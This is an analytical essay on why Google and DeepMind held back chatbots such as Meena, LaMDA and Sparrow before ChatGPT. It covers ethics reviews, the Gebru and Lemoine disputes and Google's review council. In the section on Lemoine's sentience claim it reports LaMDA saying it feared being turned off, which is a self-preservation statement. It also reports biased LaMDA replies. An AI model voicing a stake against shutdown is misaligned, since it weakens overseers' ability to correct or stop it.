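Hassabis said this after language models had succeeded, but he has said similar things elsewhere. In 2025 he told Perrigo that language had gone further on its own than "maybe I would have thought possible". ChatGPT did not immediately change his mind. In March 2023 he told Axios that chatbots were "somewhat toy demonstrations" and still lacked planning, reasoning and memory.

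These doubts can help explain DeepMind's priorities. The lab made its name with programs that learned to play games, while OpenAI put more of its effort into training models on huge amounts of text. According to Mallaby's book, Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's approach as brute force. A lab with that attitude would be less likely to set up a team to turn a chatbot into a product.

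The doubts are a much weaker explanation for what happened to Sparrow in September 2022. By then DeepMind had trained Chinchilla, one of the strongest language models of its time, and Hassabis was an author of the Sparrow paper and one of the project's two research advisers. Even if he believed that language alone would never produce human-level intelligence, he could still have thought a chatbot worth releasing because people might find it useful.

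In the extract, Hassabis explains why he underrated the technology, but he does not connect this with a decision about Sparrow. In the interview that Rosa Del Mar summarised, Mallaby said instead that DeepMind was reluctant to release chatbots because they could be toxic and make things up. This is second-hand evidence from 2026, but it agrees with what Irving said at the time.

### How DeepMind decided what to release

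DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee to judge the ethics of its work. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) described it in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, eight days before the company announced Sparrow. The committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations, and could suggest that a team change or slow its work. Its changing membership included engineers, ethicists, and specialists in safety, security and policy. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, chaired it. She told TIME that any disagreements went to the company's executive leaders, who made the final decision.

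The committee was willing to approve very open releases. Before releasing AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts on matters such as biology, biosecurity and human rights. They concluded that AlphaFold would not make it much easier to cause harm with proteins, and many argued for free access. They also persuaded DeepMind to include its low-confidence predictions, clearly labeled. The committee then endorsed releasing the program's code and a free database, which grew to more than 200 million structures.

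AlphaFold was easier to evaluate than a chatbot. Scientists can check a predicted protein against the real one, and AlphaFold can give a confidence estimate for each part of a prediction. Irving made this comparison when he told VentureBeat that in conversation "there will be no full definition of success". Sparrow gave users a passage to check its answer against, but no estimate of how likely the answer was to be right.

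The committee allowed some work that carried a risk. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's ethics board had debated whether to publish the research behind Chinchilla, which showed how to get a more capable model from the same amount of computing power. The worry was that less careful companies would use it. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because, he said, "we weren't the only people to know".

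No similar account exists for Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues wrote that an independent ethics committee had reviewed the design of their study, including what they paid participants, but that review concerned how the people who tested the chatbot were treated. Nobody involved appears to have said publicly whether the Institutional Review Committee discussed a release, whether anyone asked for one, or who would have had to agree to it. If the researchers thought Sparrow was not ready, they may never have asked to release it.

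Alphabet owned DeepMind and could in principle have stopped a release that DeepMind wanted. In 2021 it had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure. When TIME asked what would happen if the leaders of the two companies disagreed, Ibrahim answered, "We haven't had that issue yet." She was speaking in general terms, and an executive of a subsidiary would be unlikely to disclose a dispute with its owner. But if her answer was accurate, Alphabet had not overruled DeepMind's leaders on Sparrow by the time TIME published it.

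## What Google staff objected to, and what came of it

The people who built DeepMind's Sparrow judged that it was not ready, but at Google the best-known objections came from people outside the team that built the chatbots. Timnit Gebru co-wrote a critical paper about language models in 2020. Blake Lemoine tested LaMDA for bias and came to believe that it was sentient. Both lost their jobs after disputes with the company, which casts some doubt on the common story that ethicists stopped Google's chatbots.

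Staff objections sometimes decide what a company does, as in 2018, when Google employees protested against a Pentagon drone contract and the company did not renew it. Staff can also influence a company without getting what they ask for. Leaders may cite a concern as their own reason for waiting while giving no say to the staff who raised it, or they may reject a complaint but become more cautious because the dispute has become public.

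### The paper on large language models

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that two responsible-AI teams attended but nobody invited the Ethical AI team, which Gebru led with Margaret Mitchell. That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethics of these models. Bender hadn't, so they wrote a paper with Mitchell and several others.

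*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) drew on earlier studies, rather than new experiments, to question the race to build ever larger models, starting with the energy it consumed. One study had estimated that developing a single model with a computationally intensive search for the best design released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as 57 average people cause in a year. The paper argued that the people most exposed to climate change would benefit least, because developers built few such models for their languages.

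Bender and colleagues also argued that the training text had become too large for anyone to check. It came from the internet, where some groups write far more than others. OpenAI had collected the text for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering could make the imbalance worse. The makers of one large collection had discarded every page containing any of about 400 banned words, mostly related to sex, which probably removed many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Tests for bias would also miss some biases, because testers have to know in advance which groups to ask about. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as developers could afford to document.

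Bender and colleagues also warned of wasted research. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", the paper's best-known phrase, because it strings words together according to probability, without reference to their meaning. They therefore doubted that higher scores on language tests brought researchers any closer to machines that understand language.

Their last argument was that readers look for a mind behind any fluent text. Extremists could use a model to fill a message board with imaginary supporters and make a recruit feel part of a crowd. Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Fluent text can mislead people whether or not language models understand anything.

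The conclusion of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" applies to both Meena and LaMDA, though the paper discusses neither. Bender and colleagues warned that software made to imitate people believably could do extreme harm, and called such work "a bright line in ethical AI development". Google's researchers had put "human-like" in the title of the Meena paper and scored the chatbot against real people. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to understand the likely harms before building such systems, but did not ask for a ban. They objected to the growth of language models at least as much as to their release. Google went on to build LaMDA, a far larger model than Meena.

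### The order to withdraw the paper

Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, about the paper while she was drafting it, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. She submitted it for internal review on 7 October 2020 and received approval a day later, according to Vice. In late November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, gave her about a week to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors.

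Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, then read her a list of complaints that Kacholia had told him not to send her. Gebru said the list criticised the paper as too bleak and claimed that Google had engineered its uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. She wrote six pages in reply, asking how she could revise the paper. Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had carried out the order.

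On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was ready. She also emailed an internal list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they changed nothing. The next day Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately, saying parts of that email were unfit for a manager. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

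Dean gave Google's account in an email to staff, which Platformer printed alongside Gebru's in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the paper had arrived a day before its deadline, though reviews needed two weeks, and had gone to the conference before reviewers could respond. He said a later review found that it overlooked recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that he and Kacholia had made the final decision.

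Both sides therefore agree that someone at Google approved the paper before the company objected to it. Lateness seems a weak reason for withdrawing it, because an employee group produced internal data showing that 41% of such approvals came after the deadline. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and did mention some of the research on efficiency and bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their references. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

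Dean's point about energy had some merit. The 284-tonne figure came from an unusually energy-intensive method, while an ordinary training run for a basic version of Google's BERT took about as much energy as a flight across America. But authors can usually fix such an omission by adding a paragraph, so Dean's reasons explain a request for changes better than an order to withdraw the paper.

Simonite could not find out who wanted the paper stopped, or why. One employee familiar with research reviews told him that resistance grew as research came closer to search and ads. Others suspected that rival responsible-AI teams resented the intrusion. Gebru had also clashed with managers over the treatment of women and Black employees, and she told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she did not think the paper alone explained how things ended. Whatever the reason, the dispute was over publishing research,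 and Simonite's long account of Gebru's team's work does not mention any request to release Meena.

### The promise to double the ethics group

By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too. It said she had copied confidential documents, while her lawyers pointed to the concerns she had raised about race and gender. Google then put its responsible-AI teams under Marian Croak, an engineering executive. In May Croak promised to double her group to 200 researchers over the coming years, and said Pichai would increase the budget of a team that checked products for harm. She said careless development "severely damages the brand" (Kanebridge News, *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*).

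A year later, Google would not give Tech Brew any figures for the group's growth (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022). Alex Hanna, a researcher who had left that February to join Gebru's new institute, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak said the teams were still growing. She had set no deadline, so Google had not strictly broken its promise.

More researchers would not necessarily have had more power. Lemoine, who still worked in Croak's division, told Tech Brew that product groups outside research did not need its ethics reviews. His colleagues had to persuade them that ethics would improve the product, and if they failed, the product went ahead anyway. He said YouTube and Safe Search were exceptions and had asked for help. But Lemoine was describing only his own division, and Google had a separate team that tested AI projects before launch.

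### Lemoine's tests for bias

In 2021 Google was checking whether LaMDA was safe enough to use in products. Lemoine told Futurism in 2023 that the people in charge had a long list of possible problems but nobody to examine bias, so his manager offered his services. He had earlier invented a method for reducing bias in AI systems. For one quarter, part of his job was to try different activities and conversations with LaMDA, note problems and report them to the team building it, which could then retrain it.

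Lemoine has made only a few of his findings public. Business Insider's *An engineer who was fired by Google says its AI chatbot is* (2022) gives two. When he asked LaMDA to imitate a Black man from Georgia, it suggested going for fried chicken and waffles. When he asked about religious groups, it said Muslims were more violent than Christians. He blamed the narrow backgrounds of the engineers and the lack of training text from many cultures, which is close to what Bender and colleagues had argued. Google responded that LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews. In the comments Business Insider reported, Google did not dispute the two examples.

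Two replies can't show how often LaMDA was biased, and Lemoine did not say whether the builders later corrected them. But they are believable, because Google's crowdworkers had found that bias was the second most common problem in LaMDA's unfiltered replies. Lemoine also told Futurism that training LaMDA to help users had led it to psychoanalyse them, and that he had warned Google about this. He said this after reports that a Belgian man had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot, so hindsight may have influenced his memory.

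This was ordinary product testing, and it normally led to a correction rather than a cancelled launch. Lemoine says his safety concerns helped stop a release planned for autumn 2022, but he is the only source for that.

### Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient

While testing LaMDA, Lemoine noticed it talking about its rights and being a person. In April 2022 he sent executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" It included a conversation in which the chatbot said it was afraid of being turned off. He told Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it with experiments.

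Blaise Aguera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of the responsible innovation team, examined the claim and rejected it. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, said there was "lots of evidence against it" and that such systems imitate conversations in their training text. Aguera y Arcas himself had just written in The Economist that, when using LaMDA, he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent.

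When Tiku tried LaMDA herself and asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said she had not treated it like a person, so it had assumed she wanted a robot. But if LaMDA's answers depended on what the questioner seemed to want, as his explanation implies, its statements to him were not good evidence of sentience.

Google put Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality policy. He had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoken to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. Business Insider instead linked the leave to documents he had given a US senator about religious discrimination by the chatbot. Prater (2022), in *Google's AI chatbot*, reports Lemoine as saying that the leave followed his publication of the transcripts, but Tiku's article of 11 June says he went public after Google suspended him.

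Google fired Lemoine on 22 July. Kantrowitz (2022) reported in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* that he announced it hours later while recording a podcast. According to Dawn's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022), the company said he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies. Its stated reason for firing him was therefore what he had disclosed, not his bias findings. Google also called the sentience claim "wholly unfounded" in a statement printed in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

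Google's critics did not all agree. Lemoine believed the chatbot was a person and was worried about how Google treated it. Mitchell, who had once introduced him to new colleagues as Google's conscience, read a short version of his document and saw only a computer program. She and Gebru were worried that people would mistake a chatbot for a person, and AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022) quotes an article in which they wrote that Lemoine's claim was exactly what they had warned would happen.

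His opinion of Google also changed. In June 2022 he told Tech Brew that the company was "heading in the right direction" on AI ethics. In July, after his dismissal, he called its ethics work a fig leaf. In 2023 he told Futurism that Google was acting in a way it believed was safe and responsible.

### Suleyman's account of a divided company

In July 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, described a much wider disagreement. He recalled that half of Google were sceptics and the other half saw LaMDA as the future of search. He was among those who wanted to launch it, and ITPro quoted him as saying, "We were desperate to try and ship it."

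Suleyman left Google in early 2022, so he did not see from the inside how it handled Lemoine's public claims, the opening of AI Test Kitchen or the last months before ChatGPT. ITPro places him at Google when ChatGPT came out, but the same article reports that he had launched his next company, Inflection AI, several months earlier.

His "half" is an impression he recalled more than three years later, after losing the argument. He did not say what jobs the sceptics had, but some worried about Google's search business, which suggests they were not all ethics staff. An even split doesn't explain why LaMDA stayed inside the company, unless most of the people with authority over a launch were sceptics.

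### Whether ethicists stopped the chatbots

The evidence supports a different kind of influence in each case.

| Case | Most likely influence on Google's restraint |
|---|---|
| The 2020 paper | Leaders cited similar concerns, but there is no sign that the paper decided a refusal |
| Gebru's departure | A public dispute that probably made executives more cautious |
| Lemoine's bias findings | Material for the builders to fix; leaders cited fairness in general, and only Lemoine says that his concerns helped stop a release |
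| Lemoine's sentience claim | Leaders rejected it, but the publicity probably added to their caution |
| The sceptics Suleyman recalled | Possibly decisive, if they included people who could refuse a launch |

The disputes with Gebru and Lemoine cannot be the whole reason Google kept its chatbots from the public. Google cited safety and bias when it withheld a public demonstration of Meena in January 2020, eight months before Gebru contacted Bender. Pichai showed LaMDA on stage less than six months after Gebru's departure, and Google let the first outsiders use it about a month after firing Lemoine. The 2018 campaign had opposed a contract, but the employees' petition was about Gebru's treatment rather than the release of a chatbot.

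Leaders used some of the same arguments as their critics. In June 2022, while rejecting Lemoine's claim, Gabriel said that Google was being careful with LaMDA because of "valid concerns on fairness and factuality". But the engineers who built Meena had raised concerns about bias themselves, so his statement doesn't show that the ethicists had persuaded anyone.

There is better evidence that publicity had an effect. Dean admitted in May 2021 that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics, and the Wall Street Journal later attributed executives' wariness of public demonstrations partly to the controversies over bias and sentience. But none of this ties either dispute to a particular refusal. The clearest change after Gebru left was that Google controlled research more tightly, with lawyers and product teams giving more input on sensitive papers. Nicholas Carlini,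 a Google researcher, complained that company lawyers had toned down another paper on language models and removed references to Google's technology.

Gebru does not claim to have stopped anything. The often-repeated statement that people who warned of harms "were never empowered" is The Philadelphia Inquirer's paraphrase of her. She herself said they were lucky to be invited to a meeting, and the September 2020 meeting on language models was one they missed.

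"Never" is not literally true. Gebru's team got Gmail to stop suggesting gendered pronouns in its automatic replies. It also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for media customers it had vetted, while Amazon and Microsoft sold services with far fewer restrictions. In that case, ethics staff helped hold back a product and the revenue it might have earned, but there is no comparable account of their work on Meena or LaMDA.

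## Who could refuse or approve a release

Ethics researchers at Google could object to a chatbot but could not stop one. In 2018 Google set up a formal review of AI projects, with a council of senior executives to decide the hardest cases. The company has disclosed that this council reviewed LaMDA twice in 2022 and chose more testing over a faster launch. The refusals before 2022 are harder to trace because the published accounts attribute them to "executives" or "leadership" without naming anyone.

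### The AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) lists seven objectives, under which AI should:

1. benefit society, by a margin that substantially exceeds the foreseeable risks
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias
3. be safe, which includes testing it in constrained settings
4. be accountable to people, who should be able to give feedback and appeal
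5. protect privacy by design
6. meet high scientific standards
7. be available for uses that fit the other principles.

Google also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything that goes against international law and human rights.

None of the principles mentions chatbots or sets a threshold for approval. In December 2018 Google wrote that it had deliberately kept them high-level so they could adapt to new technology. Someone could therefore reject a chatbot for unfair bias without saying how much bias would have been acceptable. The first principle also favours caution, since a product would fail it if its benefits only slightly outweighed its risks.

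Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) gives a fuller text of the seventh principle, which commits the company to considering whether a technology is unique or already generally available. A chatbot as fluent as Meena was unusual in 2020, but not after ChatGPT. So the same principles could support refusing a release in one year and approving it in another, even if the chatbot had not improved.

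### How a review worked

Any Google employee could ask for a review of a product, research paper, partnership or idea. Reviewers also looked through planned projects for risky ones. A formal review was meant for sensitive fields and for cases where the ethical problems or their remedies were unclear, so many projects never had one. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page outline, divides the work into four steps:

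1. **Intake.** Reviewers identify the principles that apply.
2. **Analysis.** They weigh the possible benefits and harms, compare the project with earlier cases, much as a court uses precedents, and consult specialists in privacy, security and fairness.
3. **Adjustment.** They recommend tests and safeguards, and the project team changes its plans.
4. **Decision.** They decide whether Google should go ahead. If the decision could affect several products, a council of senior executives makes it instead.

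The responsible innovation team ran this process. Jen Gennai founded and led the team, which began with half a dozen full-time employees. It included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. It was separate from the research division where Blake Lemoine worked, so his remark that product groups could ignore his division's ethics reviews does not mean they could ignore this team.

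Part of the team's job was to test products for bias and other weaknesses. Google expanded this testing in late 2021 with a programme of more than 70 trained advisers in 40 offices, according to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). De Freitas and Shazeer had made their requests before then, so Meena would have faced a smaller testing operation than LaMDA did in 2022.

Google's image generator Imagen is the best-documented example of testing that loosened a restriction. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* explains that reviewers worried about fake pictures of real people, violent images and stereotypes. Google at first blocked Imagen from drawing people, even for employees. This disappointed employees, especially since other companies' generators could draw people. Researchers then produced 20,000 artificial faces and checked whether an existing program could pick out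 the photorealistic ones. It could, so Google allowed pictures of people as long as no face looked like a photograph.

Google still did not release Imagen itself, because it tended to draw people with lighter skin and to show them in jobs that matched Western gender stereotypes. In its account, Google doesn't identify who made either decision.

In 2022 reviewers could approve a project, approve it with recommendations, or call for more extensive rework. Google wrote that most projects could launch if their teams adopted the reviewers' suggestions. It also told reviewers to consider the harm of *not* launching a project, such as a medical tool that might help doctors diagnose disease. That consideration would have done little to support releasing a chatbot in 2020 or 2021, because few people outside Google knew what they were going without.

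Google's descriptions of the review process give no time limit. The closest public example of how long a review took comes from Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses and had its own review committees. In September 2020 a financial company asked it for an AI system to judge who should get a loan. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) reported that a committee of about 20 people unanimously rejected the idea the next month, although Google Cloud thought the market could be worth billions of dollars a year. LaMDA's reviews took place over a longer period, but Google has not said how long each one lasted.

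### The Advanced Technology Review Council

The hardest cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, or ATRC. Google described it in 2021 as a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. Reuters reported that it had more than a dozen members, including executives and engineers. The council could order large changes to a project or stop it. Google does not name the members in its descriptions of the council.

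The council used these powers to hold back new services that claimed to read people's emotions from their faces, partly because different cultures associate the same expression with different feelings. It backed a decision not to sell general-purpose face recognition, and years later it approved a much narrower service for recognising celebrities. It also decided that Google would not publish the code and models behind its most flexible text-to-speech systems, which people could have used to imitate someone's voice.

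In several of these reviews, Google published the research but withheld the model, including for a 2019 text-to-speech paper and a 2020 study of how to fool software that detects fake videos. Google did the same with Meena, so a decision to withhold it would have fitted an established pattern, whoever made it.

In 2021 the council considered large language models as a group and ruled that research could continue "cautiously" but that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. Before then, a language model got a full review only if someone requested one or reviewers selected the model. Google does not give the month, so the ruling may have come before or after De Freitas and Shazeer decided to leave.

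The council then reviewed LaMDA itself twice in 2022. Google wrote that the council decided to put rigorous testing and guardrails "above speeding the technology to market". This is the clearest official statement that a specific group inside Google chose to delay LaMDA. But Google did not say what the council was asked to approve, when it met or how its members voted. The council may have turned down a general release, or it may have approved AI Test Kitchen on condition that it stayed narrow. Google's update also covers the whole of 2022, so the company may have chosen these words after ChatGPT had made the delay embarrassing.

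Google said LaMDA had been through 11 separate AI Principles reviews by the time of that update. It had given the same number that summer when it answered Lemoine's criticisms, so either there were no more reviews in the autumn or the update repeated an old figure. Not all of the reviews ended in refusal, since AI Test Kitchen alone needed several and Google let outsiders use it.

### Documented and inferred steps

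Google's publications document how projects entered review, what reviewers did, what the council could decide and how often the council reviewed LaMDA. They describe how the process was supposed to work, and Google had an interest in making it look thorough.

A request to release Meena may have reached the council, but this is only an inference. One of Google's reasons for sending a case to the executives was that it affected more than one product, and a general chatbot could have affected both Search and Assistant. The refusal Gaurav Nemade described was also based on the AI Principles, which suggests a formal review, but an executive could have cited the principles in a meeting without one.

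Google also did not explain what happened after a favourable review. It described no requirement to launch a product that had passed, and some part of the company still had to want the product, pay for it and take responsibility for it. De Freitas and Shazeer worked on the chatbot in a research group, so they probably needed a product team or a senior executive to adopt it as well as reviewers to approve it.

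### The known requests

Reporters have described six occasions on which Google turned down a wider use of Meena or LaMDA, or let a plan for one lapse.

| Request or plan | Date | Who refused | Reason reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Meena | Around 2020 | "Google leadership" | Did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness | Nemade, in Fox Business |
| Access for outside researchers | Before late 2021 | "Google executives" | None given for this request | Unnamed people, in Fox Business |
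| LaMDA in Google Assistant | From 2020 | "Google executives", though experiments went ahead | None given for this request | Unnamed people, in Fox Business |
| Public demonstration | Before late 2021, after the requests about researchers and Assistant | "Google executives" | None given for this request | Unnamed people, in Fox Business |
| Release at the May 2022 conference | Spring 2022 | "The company" | Controversy inside Google over Lemoine's conclusions | Lemoine, in Fox Business |
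| Wider release | Planned for the end of 2022 | Nobody named | None given | Lemoine, in The Philadelphia Inquirer |

The first five rows all come from the Wall Street Journal article that Fox Business republished. Other outlets repeated it, including Android Police, which credited the Journal, but they add no further evidence. The Journal's unnamed sources said executives cited safety and fairness "in at least one instance". That may be the refusal Nemade described. If so, the reasons for the other refusals are unknown.

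Nemade is the only named person to describe a formal refusal. He said that the Meena team wanted at least a limited release of its chatbot, as OpenAI had done in giving researchers a version of GPT-2, but that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not satisfy the AI Principles. As the product manager at the time, Nemade was well placed to hear the answer, but the article doesn't say who gave it or whether he was present.

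The first two requests may have been the same request. A limited release like OpenAI's would have meant access for researchers, which is the second request in the table. Google was publicly considering something similar in January 2020, when Adiwardana and Luong wrote that it might share the trained model. This supports Nemade's account because the question was open at about the right time. The concerns in their post, safety and bias, are also close to the reason he remembered.

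The Google Assistant team tested LaMDA on users' questions, so someone had allowed the work to begin, but Google withheld a public version. The team was also among those that asked for AI Principles reviews in 2022, but Google does not say whether any of those reviews concerned LaMDA.

Google eventually granted part of the request for a public demonstration. It showed recorded conversations in May 2021 and opened AI Test Kitchen in August 2022, after the two engineers who made the request had left.

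Lemoine's account of May 2022 is consistent with the dates, since he had sent executives his document on LaMDA's supposed sentience in April, just before the conference. But Google did announce AI Test Kitchen there, so the release he remembered may have been an earlier or broader version of that app. His other claim is weaker, because by the end of 2022 he had been out of the company for five months, and a plan can lapse without anyone refusing it. The council's 2021 ruling would have required a full review before a full public launch, and Google has not mentioned one.

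### Pichai's intervention and the founders' departure

By 2021 De Freitas and Shazeer were frustrated that Google would not release LaMDA, and they began preparing to leave and start a company. According to people who spoke to the Journal, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it.

They left late that year and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November. They told colleagues they had been frustrated that they couldn't release the chatbot to the public. In a video interview posted in January 2023, Shazeer said it had "caused a bit of a stir inside of Google" but that they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Character opened its chatbots to users in 2022.

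The episode shows that the dispute had reached the chief executive at least a year before ChatGPT. Pichai knew that two of his leading researchers might leave and what would probably keep them. He may have agreed that LaMDA was not ready, or been unwilling to promise a result before the reviewers had finished. The Journal's sources did not say which, or whether the pair had asked him for a promise.

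### The case that top executives held the veto

People who knew about the requests consistently said that executives refused them, and most members of the council that reviewed LaMDA in 2022 were executives. The Free Press Journal reported in April 2026 that Pichai denied that Google had missed the first wave of chatbots and said it had chosen to wait because of safety concerns.

Executives also controlled the review process. In January 2023, Google was reported to have proposed a "green lane" that would shorten its reviews of AI products. If leaders could speed up the process after ChatGPT, they could probably have done so earlier.

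But "executives" could mean a vice president in research, the members of the council or Pichai, and their reasons may have differed. The council's membership rotated, so the people who dealt with LaMDA in 2022 may not have been the ones who turned down Meena. Seniority alone was apparently not enough to get a launch. ITPro quotes even Mustafa Suleyman as saying he "got frustrated" because "we couldn't launch LaMDA", though he did not say who prevented it.

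### The case that the review process decided

Nemade's account supports this view best, since the stated reason for refusing Meena was that it failed to meet the principles reviewers applied. Google's spokesman also mentioned the chatbot's many reviews when he confirmed that the company had barred wider releases. Google tested LaMDA, restricted it to three tasks and then let in small groups of outsiders, which also looks like the result of a cautious review.

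However, the process usually ended in approval with changes. A review that found too much bias in Meena would normally have led to a list of improvements and another attempt, and this had happened by the time of AI Test Kitchen. The process does not explain why Google refused access even to a small group of outside researchers, who could have helped find the faults.

The review may also have supplied the official reason for a decision that leaders made on other grounds. Nemade later said that public relations was always on leaders' minds, and none of the seven principles mentions the company's image. His two explanations are compatible whether leaders feared a scandal and the principles gave them a respectable reason to refuse, or they sincerely applied the principles and also worried about publicity.

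Reviewers had limited power. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that large technology companies' checks on the ethics of new AI were less established than their checks on privacy and data security. Dylan Baker, an engineer who left Google's Ethical AI team in February 2022, told Tech Brew that more money for the team would not change who held power, because leaders could fire everyone in it. Baker worked in the research division, not for Gennai, but her team also had to pass its hardest cases up to executives. Because executives were the final reviewers, it is difficult to say whether the veto belonged to them or to the review process.

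### The case that no one in particular held it

A former Google director told WIRED in March 2025 that thousands of people could veto a product but no one could approve one. Google has said that no single team was accountable. On this view, LaMDA could remain unreleased without a determined opponent, because so many people could veto it that somebody would object.

Google's description of its process makes this plausible. Product teams had their own specialists in privacy, user experience and safety. A privacy council examined every project. Some divisions had their own AI committees, and above them were the responsible innovation team and the ATRC. In Google Cloud, a committee of four senior executives had to approve certain custom AI deals unanimously, so any one of them could block a deal unless someone escalated it. There is no evidence that LaMDA faced a similar rule.

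A simple calculation shows how many small risks of refusal add up. Suppose a launch needs ten separate approvals and each has a 90% chance of success (invented figures). If the decisions are independent, the chance of getting all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about one in three, even though every reviewer says yes nine times out of ten. Real reviewers talk to each other and can ask for changes instead of refusing, so the true odds would be better than this. But each change takes time, and a later reviewer may want a different one.

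The incentives also favored delay. Someone who approved a chatbot could expect blame if it insulted users, but would probably hear no public complaints for delaying it, because people did not know what they were missing. The council was the only part of the process that Google described as weighing business opportunities against ethical risks. If a project stalled below the council, perhaps nobody there was responsible for pointing out the possible drawbacks of delay.

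The director's remark is not literally true, since Google approved many AI products in these years, including AI Test Kitchen. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) described a group of senior experts from across Alphabet who had the authority to make launch decisions and were accountable for them. Google's accounts of the process from 2020 to 2022 no longer mention such a group. Google may have dropped the group or only changed how it described the process, but the omission makes it less clear who could approve a release.

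The remark also dates from more than two years after ChatGPT and describes Google's products in general. It fits Suleyman's frustration and the spokesman's "various reasons" as a description of seeking approval for LaMDA, but it does not fit the refusal of Meena, which Nemade attributed to the company's leaders and a stated rule.

It also does not explain Pichai's decisions. No one has described a person or committee inside Google that could have overruled him if he had ordered a release. In 2021 he spoke to De Freitas and Shazeer himself but let them leave without promising a release, though that promise might have kept them at Google. He announced Bard in February 2023, when ChatGPT was already a success.

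## What later chatbot releases show about the explanations

Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. Bard ran on LaMDA, and employees who tested it complained of false and dangerous answers, much like the faults Google had given as reasons for holding LaMDA back. Google's decision to release Bard despite these faults is useful evidence about its earlier refusals. Character.AI, the start-up that De Freitas and Shazeer founded after leaving Google, is a second case, because the same inventors released chatbots without Google's reviews.

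### The order to build Bard

The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that within nine days of ChatGPT's release, Pichai decided to get a range of AI products ready immediately. The newspaper called the decision an edict and said that edicts were rare at Google. Four employees had already prepared for a meeting of senior executives on the safety of Google's products, but the agenda changed, and on a Friday in December 2022 Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told them to spend the next few days making new slides. Walker had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, which reviewed LaMDA twice that year, to drop its usual caution.

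Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved teams onto new AI products, as 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reported that month. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had spent little time there since 2019, but they came back for several meetings and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. The New York Times learned this from two people with knowledge of the meetings, and it also saw a slide presentation that promised more than 20 new products in 2023. Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews, and the presentation said the company would let teams do some of their own reviewing and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

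| Date | Event | Days after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2022 | Pichai has ordered the new products | 9 |
| By mid-December | The review council meets | Fewer than 14 |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | 68 |
| 8 February | Alphabet loses about $100 billion in market value | 70 |
| 21 March | Google admits the first members of the public | 111 |

WIRED later reported that Google gave Sissie Hsiao, the manager in charge of Bard, 100 days to produce a rival to ChatGPT. This is consistent with the gap of about 102 days between Pichai's order and Bard's public release.

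Google could work so fast because it already had the technology. Jack Krawczyk, who led Bard's product team, told First Round Review in late 2023 that he had been testing versions of the chatbot since he joined the project in 2020, and that the technology had "been ready for quite a while". He and his colleagues first tried to put it into Google Assistant, but they struggled because people expect an assistant to be right about the time and the weather, and the model made things up. In late 2022 they settled on a separate website.

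This gives a reason for keeping LaMDA out of the public version of Assistant, an earlier refusal that reporters left unexplained. It also raises a question about the other refusals, because a separate website would have kept LaMDA's mistakes out of Assistant and Search in 2021 too. Krawczyk did not say why Google didn't choose one then.

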